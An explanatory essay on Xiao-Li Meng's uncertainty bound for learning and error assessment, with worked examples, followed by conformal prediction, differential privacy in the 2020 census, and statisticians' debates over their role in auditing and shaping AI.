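Suppose a technician weighs an object 100 times on a scale whose readings are normally distributed around the true weight, with a standard deviation of 10 grams. The mean of the readings has a variance of 10²/100 = 1, the lowest possible for an unbiased estimate. Once she has taken the mean, the only information left is in the differences among the readings. With normal data, these differences are independent of the mean. She can use them to estimate how noisy the scale is, but not to tell whether her mean is too high or too low.

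Now suppose she estimates the weight from the first 50 readings alone, which doubles the variance to 2. The other 50 give a second mean, also with a variance of 2. As an error assessor she uses the first mean minus the second, which has a variance of 4. Its covariance with the error of the first mean is 2, because the second half of the readings has nothing to do with that error. Therefore

squared correlation = 2² ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.5

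relative regret = (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5

The two are equal, so the assessor is as good as the theorem allows. The regret is 0.5 rather than 1 because Meng divides the extra variance by the variance of the estimate in use, not that of the best estimate.

If the two means are 503 and 499 grams, the technician's best guess from the difference is that the first is 2 grams too high. Subtracting the 2 grams gives 501, the mean of all 100 readings. This is the best estimate, and she can learn nothing more about its error from the difference between the halves. If she holds back a smaller share, the variance rises less, but she also learns less about the error. With 90 readings for the estimate and 10 in reserve, the variance rises by 11% and the squared correlation is 0.1.

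Meng concludes that it may be prudent to reserve some information for assessing error rather than use it all for learning. He thinks this applies particularly when developers deliberately add randomness to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns the random quirks of its training data. The weighing example gives this advice little support. Once the technician has seen the difference between the halves, half of the first mean's variance remains unexplained. This leaves a variance of 1, the same as for the full mean, so she knows the weight no better than if she had used all the readings at once. Reserving data makes more sense for a flexible model, which can fit its training data so closely that its faults no longer show up there.

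### Actual error and average error

The technician can still report how large her error is likely to be. She divides the variance of the 100 readings by 100, and the result on average equals the mean's expected squared error. Meng finds this standard practice odd because, under the normal model, the result is independent of the squared error she actually made. He doubts that statisticians would knowingly accept such an estimate anywhere else. He calls applying average behaviour to a single case a leap of faith, although he thinks every school of statistics has to make some kind of leap.

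The calculated variance is more informative when someone compares many studies. If other technicians use scales that are more or less noisy, those with larger calculated variances will tend to have made larger errors. But Meng shows that even then, the correlation between the calculated variance and the actual squared error cannot exceed about 0.58 when the errors are normally distributed.

This distinction also limits what the theorem implies about AI. The theorem restricts guesses about the direction and amount of a particular error, while a standard error describes only how large errors tend to be, and a stated confidence of 70% describes only how likely an error is. Meng gives an example in which the best estimate and its estimated variance rise and fall together exactly, without contradicting the bound. A chatbot could likewise correctly indicate that a date it gives is probably wrong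 without being able to predict whether the true date is earlier or later. The theorem gives no reason to think that the Gemini models' low hallucination rates are impossible or that other developers could not match them.

Other assumptions narrow the bound's scope further. Meng measures error by its square and relevance by linear correlation, and he acknowledges that neither choice suits every problem. The method and the assessor must also both be unbiased, which he calls a key limitation. He proves an approximate version for biases that shrink as the data grow, which covers maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method. But many machine learning methods are designed to allow some bias in exchange for lower variance, and nobody has shown that a large language model comes close to any statistical optimum, so the bound is at most an analogy for such systems.

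Meng's title compares the paper's result with Werner Heisenberg's principle that a particle's position and momentum cannot both have an arbitrarily small spread. Meng argues that the link is more than a metaphor, because both results follow from a limit on how strongly two quantities can vary together given their separate variances. The two results share this algebra, but the success of quantum physics is not evidence for a general law of learning. Meng put a question mark in the title and invited readers to look for "free lunches". He returned to the subject on 4 August 2026, in a session he organised on statistics and quantum foundations at a conference of statisticians. The American Statistical Association listed his talk as *No Free Lunch: From a Simultaneous (Machine) Learning Impossibility to Heisenberg's Uncertainty Principle*.

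### Separate test data and conformal prediction

A developer who sets aside 1,000 cases before training can measure how well one fitted model performs. Because the model was not trained on those cases, its average error on them is an unbiased estimate of its average error on similar future cases. If she then refits the model to all the data, her estimate is for the earlier version. Bates and colleagues found that refitting can make her confidence interval slightly too narrow, though they do not consider this a practical concern.

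Reserving test data does not avoid Meng's bound, because the developer gives up whatever accuracy those cases would have added in training. A test score is also an average, so users who know that a model is wrong on 5% of test cases still do not know which of its new answers to doubt. If the test cases come from the same unrepresentative source as the training data, the score will have the same bias.

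Conformal prediction uses reserved data to put a range around each new prediction. Suppose a model has predicted the prices of 99 houses that played no part in its training. The analyst sorts the 99 errors by size and finds that the 90th smallest is £30,000. She then gives every new prediction a margin of £30,000 either way. On average, over repeated draws of the 99 houses and the new one, at least 90% of such ranges will contain the true price. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or the noise isn't normally distributed, although a poor model will produce wide ranges.

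This frees the analyst from most of the assumptions behind the usual formulas, but the guarantee is still an average. If mansions made up a ninth of sales, the ranges could contain the true price for 95% of ordinary houses and only 50% of mansions. The analyst also can't tell from a range whether a particular prediction is too high or too low, which is the kind of knowledge that Meng's theorem restricts. The method requires new cases to resemble the reserved ones, in the sense that every ordering of the 100 houses is equally likely. If the analyst sets her margin before a housing crash, it may cover far fewer than 90% of later prices.

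## What does he ask of statisticians and of those who deploy AI?

Conformal ranges stay reliable only while new cases resemble the old ones, so somebody has to check that they still do. Meng wants statisticians to do this kind of checking. He told Chen that the US Census Bureau once invited him to act as a quality control expert. He had never done anything like it, but he came to agree that the bureau's economists, who built the models, needed a statistician to judge their work. He wants AI developers to give statisticians the same role from the beginning of a project, before a system exists.

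Engineers speak of a "human in the loop" when a person reviews a system's output before anyone acts on it. Meng (2023), in *Data Science and Engineering With Human in the Loop, Behind the Loop*, extended the phrase to people behind the loop and above it. He also advises companies to hire people who are clearly strong in statistics, computing or the subject at hand, whether or not anyone calls them data scientists, and to put them on one team with a real problem to solve. He says statisticians and computer scientists should lead jointly, like co-directors of a research centre.

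These two requests are in tension. At the Census Bureau, Meng was an outsider, free to tell the economists that their models were wrong, but a statistician on the product team has a stake in the product's launch. Meng does not say how such a person would stay independent.

### Privacy and the 2020 census

Meng has spoken about privacy more often in recent years than about any other ethical question about data. He has worked on it with the statisticians Ruobin Gong and James Bailie, and in 2020 he joined an advisory group on the census, according to his curriculum vitae from the Harvard Department of Statistics. The group advised on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person.

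Suppose a town wants to publish the number of residents with a certain illness. Compare its records with a second version that lacks one resident, Anna. A publishing method is differentially private, at a level written ε, if for every possible result

probability of the result with Anna ≤ e^ε × probability of the result without Anna

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. If ε is 0.5, the factor e^ε is about 1.65. A snooper who starts with even odds on whether Anna is in the records can then end up at most 62% sure. The promise covers only what Anna's own record adds. A study that links smoking to cancer still tells an insurer something about her if she smokes, whether or not she took part.

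To keep the promise, the town can add random noise to the count. The noise often comes from a Laplace distribution with variance 2/ε², which is 8 here, so its standard deviation is about 2.8 people. That is negligible in a city with 30,000 cases, but it could obscure the true count in a village with five. Halving ε strengthens the protection and doubles the typical error.

In *Building Representative Miniatures out of Non-representative Big Data*, slides for a conference of US government statisticians, Meng (2022) places differential privacy among "design" probabilities, alongside random sampling and clinical trials. In all three, people choose and operate the source of randomness, so they know exactly how the noise behaves. They never know this about the reasons people ignore a survey. If the town publishes its method and its ε, a user can calculate that the noise stays within six people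 of the true count 95% of the time, and can widen any interval to account for it. If the town keeps the method secret, users will treat the noisy count as exact and report too little uncertainty. Secrecy would gain the town nothing, because the privacy guarantee holds even against a snooper who knows the method, as long as the random draws stay hidden.

Disclosure deals only with the error that the town adds on purpose. The records may already leave out people who never saw a doctor, and the noise comes on top of that. Meng's slides ask whether statisticians could trade usefulness for privacy more sensibly than by adding noise to defective data. He notes that sampling itself protects privacy, since it randomly leaves people out. A standard result gives the size of this benefit. If each person enters a dataset with probability q, and a method with level ε then runs on the sample, the level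 for the whole population is

new ε = ln(1 + q × (e^ε − 1))

With a 10% sample, an ε of 0.5 falls to about 0.06. Meng proposes "representative miniatures", small balanced datasets that statisticians would extract from large unbalanced ones. He also asks whether the gaps already in a dataset could protect privacy. The formula behind the 0.06 figure offers little support for this idea, because it applies only when omissions are random, and the ones that trouble Meng are not. If only people with symptoms get tested, a snooper who knows that Anna was ill can guess that she is in the data.

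A census aims to count everybody, so it cannot use sampling in this way. For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau published state populations as it had counted them and added noise to figures for smaller areas. It then adjusted the noisy figures so that no population was negative and the tables added up. If the bureau turned every negative result into zero, an empty city block with the Laplace noise from the example above would on average appear to have one resident. To keep the totals the same, the bureau would have to subtract that resident from the count for somewhere larger. After such adjustments, the final error no longer follows the published noise distribution, so a user cannot simply allow for six people either way. The adjustments made the tables look sensible but made their uncertainty harder to state. This most affects people who work with the smallest areas, such as those who draw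 voting districts.

Michael Jordan, a statistician and computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, approaches the same trade-off through economics. At an April 2025 webinar, summarised by the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS, 2025), he described a three-layer market in which users supply data to platforms, the platforms add noise, and buyers purchase the result. The amount of noise affects how many users and buyers take part. Jordan reported that society does better when the government sets a minimum level of privacy than when it dictates an exact one. His model considers whether people will agree to share their data, which Meng's slides leave out. It does not transfer easily to a census, which people must answer by law.

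### A discipline without a profession

In his column *If Statistics Must Die*, Meng writes that statistics is safe as a discipline, but that the profession needs a collective effort to avoid the fate of operations research, a comparison he had already made in his spring 2025 editorial. Operations research uses mathematics to plan things like delivery routes and crew schedules. Under Meng's distinction between discipline and profession, a field's methods can spread everywhere while the people trained in it lose their standing. The comparison is a warning rather than a forecast, since the column gives no figures on jobs or students for either field.

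He blames the profession's habits more than its rivals. Statisticians complain that other fields keep reinventing their wheels, he writes, but few of them deliver "meals on wheels", solutions that people can use straight away. In his view, they look "more like troublemakers than wheelmakers" if they warn the public about statistical fast food without making it safer or offering something healthier and just as convenient.

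Meng turns for a remedy to the historian of science Christopher Phillips, who distinguishes several styles of statistics. The traditional style, modelling and fitting, involves choosing a mathematical description of the data and estimating its unknown numbers. Meng wants to keep it and add much more of two newer styles, statistics as decision-making and statistics as consensus. He admits that both are uncomfortable, because decisions often require judgments that no data can justify and consensus may mean compromising on values or even principles. He writes that anyone who has led an organisation knows the struggle between "getting it right" and "getting it going".

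His example is a study by Jeffrey Rosenthal of winning streaks in online chess, which can look like evidence of cheating. Suppose a player wins 80% of her games, each independently of the others. In 1,000 games she can expect about 2.3 separate streaks of 20 wins or more. If her true rate is 70%, she can expect only about 0.24. Whether such a streak is suspicious therefore depends on an estimate of her skill, which the analyst has to make without firm theory. Rosenthal concluded that a surprising streak is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of cheating. Meng defends this caution because an accusation can harm someone. But the chess website still has to decide whether to ban the player, and a statistician who leaves after the modelling has no say in how the website weighs an unfair ban against an undetected cheat.

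In the interview with Chen, Meng gives an example of how he would like statisticians to help. When a dataset is too large for one computer, engineers often split it, analyse each part and average the answers. A simple case is a dataset split in two and fitted with a straight line through the origin, whose estimated slope is the sum of the products x × y divided by the sum of the squares x².

| | Sum of x × y | Sum of x² | Slope |
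|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 200 | 100 | 2.00 |
| Second part | 50 | 10 | 5.00 |
| Average of the two slopes | | | 3.50 |
| Sums added first | 250 | 110 | 2.27 |

Adding the sums before dividing gives exactly the slope that a single computer would find from all the data. The only extra work is that each machine sends two numbers instead of one. Statisticians call such sums sufficient statistics because they contain everything in the data that bears on the slope.

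Meng overstates the problem in this case when he says that averaging produces a highly biased answer. If one line describes both parts, the average of the slopes is unbiased, but it has about three times the variance of the pooled estimate when the noise is the same throughout. In more complicated models the average can be biased, though the exact remedy is often unavailable there too. The example still meets the standard he sets in the column, because it replaces a poor method with one that is just as easy to use.

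### Checks on AI, or changes to statistics

Few of Meng's colleagues think statistics can carry on as it is. Cai (2025) says in *Statistics at the Crossroads*, an address given as outgoing president of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, that the field is "at a pivotal moment". His colleagues disagree about whether statisticians should mainly provide checks on AI or mainly change their own work.

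Lin and colleagues describe a webinar in which Meng took part. The panelists worried about dwindling talent and shifting funds. They called for faster publication, more attention to data quality, and courses that include deep learning while keeping the old emphasis on uncertainty and reproducibility.

The disagreement is easier to see in a town hall at the 2024 Joint Statistical Meetings, the main annual conference of American statisticians. *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) contains the full record. Bhramar Mukherjee, a biostatistician at Yale, made the clearest case for checks. Her ten reminders of what statisticians can offer include attention to bias in training data, uncertainty quantification and rigorous comparison of AI tools. She also told her colleagues to accept that they are unlikely to build better language models. Dan Nettleton of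 Iowa State University suggested monitoring AI systems with statistical process control, a set of methods that factories use to detect when a machine drifts out of adjustment.

Xihong Lin of Harvard gave evidence that such checks matter. Polygenic risk scores predict disease from many genetic variants at once, and 86% of the studies behind them over 20 years covered European populations. Lin said the scores are only about half as accurate for Asian populations as for European ones, and a quarter as accurate for African ones. Meng would expect this pattern from a large dataset that leaves people out. Lin also asked what a statistical check on a language model would measure, a question not yet answered by those who want statisticians to quantify AI's uncertainty. The model's trillion parameters have no clear meaning individually, and nobody has defined the population that text from the whole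 internet represents.

The same speakers wanted changes in training. Nettleton argued that statisticians may need to have less knowledge in common so that the field as a whole can know more. He compared the profession to a random forest, a prediction method that combines many decision trees and works only because the trees differ. Abel Rodriguez of the University of California, Santa Cruz, said that statistics courses seldom teach basic software skills such as version control, which records every change to a program. Meng has told his own department not to spend a whole semester on linear regression. *Probing the Stochastic Machine* (2026) later proposed that students treat language models as random systems and investigate their uncertainty and robustness for themselves.

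David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, thinks most of the change must come from statistics. At the webinar that NISS summarised, he said that leaderboards, which publicly rank systems by their score on a shared test, drive AI research, and that researchers care mainly about making the "number go up". He saw little concern for trustworthiness and doubted that it would be easy to introduce with trillions of dollars at stake. But he also told statisticians to adapt to this culture. Their journals give little credit for discovering by experiment how well a method works, which he regards as a barrier to progress.

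Jordan took a different approach at the same event. He sees AI as a branch of engineering and a language model as the joint product of billions of people, so he would design people's incentives as carefully as the system itself. If people gain by supplying good data and submitting to audits, they have a reason to be trustworthy. He also thinks statisticians can make a particular contribution to causal inference, the study of what would happen if someone intervened.

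Like Mukherjee, Meng wants checks, and like Donoho, he is impatient with statisticians for waiting for others to come to them. But he mostly offers to correct the leaderboard culture, while Donoho wants statisticians to learn from it.

### Progress without academic statistics

Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, raised the hardest objection at the town hall. According to Donoho and colleagues, he pointed out that language models succeed while breaking most of the rules that statisticians teach. Their developers assume almost nothing about how the data are distributed. They use trillions of parameters, train on the single task of predicting the next piece of text, accept low-precision arithmetic and drop data that cause numerical errors. Yet the models do extremely well on exams in law, medicine and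 mathematics. Xing warned statisticians against fixating on abstract terms such as uncertainty quantification. Donoho called practically every point Xing made "solid gold" and said that statisticians were in denial.

Other statisticians have conceded much of this. Lin recalled that when ChatGPT appeared, she thought it must be overfitting, because it had far more parameters than she had been taught a model should have. She later learned of double descent, in which prediction errors rise as a model grows, as in the textbooks, and then fall again when it becomes very large. Meng told Chen that even if statisticians had thought of language models, they probably could not have built them on the same scale.

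Xing also questioned whether trust requires theory. If he has poured a glass of water safely 100 times, he asked, does he need to present equations of fluid dynamics? He does not, but interpreting that record takes statistics. A person who spills 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of making 100 clean pours in a row. The record therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the spill rate is below roughly 3% for pours under similar conditions. That is good enough for pouring water, but a system that makes a million medical decisions a day could pass the same test and still get 30,000 of them wrong. Xing suggested quantifying the uncertainty of a particular language model as a worthwhile problem, so he objects to abstraction, not to measuring error.

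Meng replies that machine learning already uses statistical ideas, often under other names. He cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that surprised the market with a strong model built from seemingly modest resources, as proof that careful thought can beat brute force. DeepSeek's success shows that efficiency helps, but not that academic statisticians contributed to it, and a critic could count it as one more success without them.

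Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, give a stronger answer, which does not depend on who invented what. They prove that no amount of computing power can recover a quantity that the data do not determine. Their result covers estimating a disease's prevalence from an imperfect test. Suppose 14% of a random sample test positive. This could happen because 10% of people are infected, and the test detects 95% of infections and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. It could also happen because 20% are infected, and the test detects 60% of infections and wrongly flags 2.5% of healthy people. The data look the same in both cases, so an estimate cannot settle on 10% in one and 20% in the other as the sample grows, and someone has to find out how accurate the test is.

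The proof shows that Meng's questions about where data come from will remain as models improve, but not that a statistician must ask them. Sosa and Betancourt accept that AI may contribute to every part of the reasoning, and a capable system could look up the test's accuracy or propose a study to measure it. Their argument therefore supports a continuing need for statistics as a discipline, but gives no reason to think the profession is less exposed than Meng fears.

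Statisticians' prospects depend partly on whether anyone will pay for their work. Meng acknowledged to Chen that people ask why they need statisticians, who do not build products. Later in the interview he said that statisticians should help build the auditing tools he wants for AI, which he calls a "counter-product". On Donoho's account, a developer earns attention and investment by climbing a leaderboard, and an audit does not improve its rank. Meng hopes that the rising cost of computing will make companies more willing to listen to statisticians. Rising costs give companies a reason to hire people who can make a model cheaper, but not necessarily people who might tell them to delay its release.
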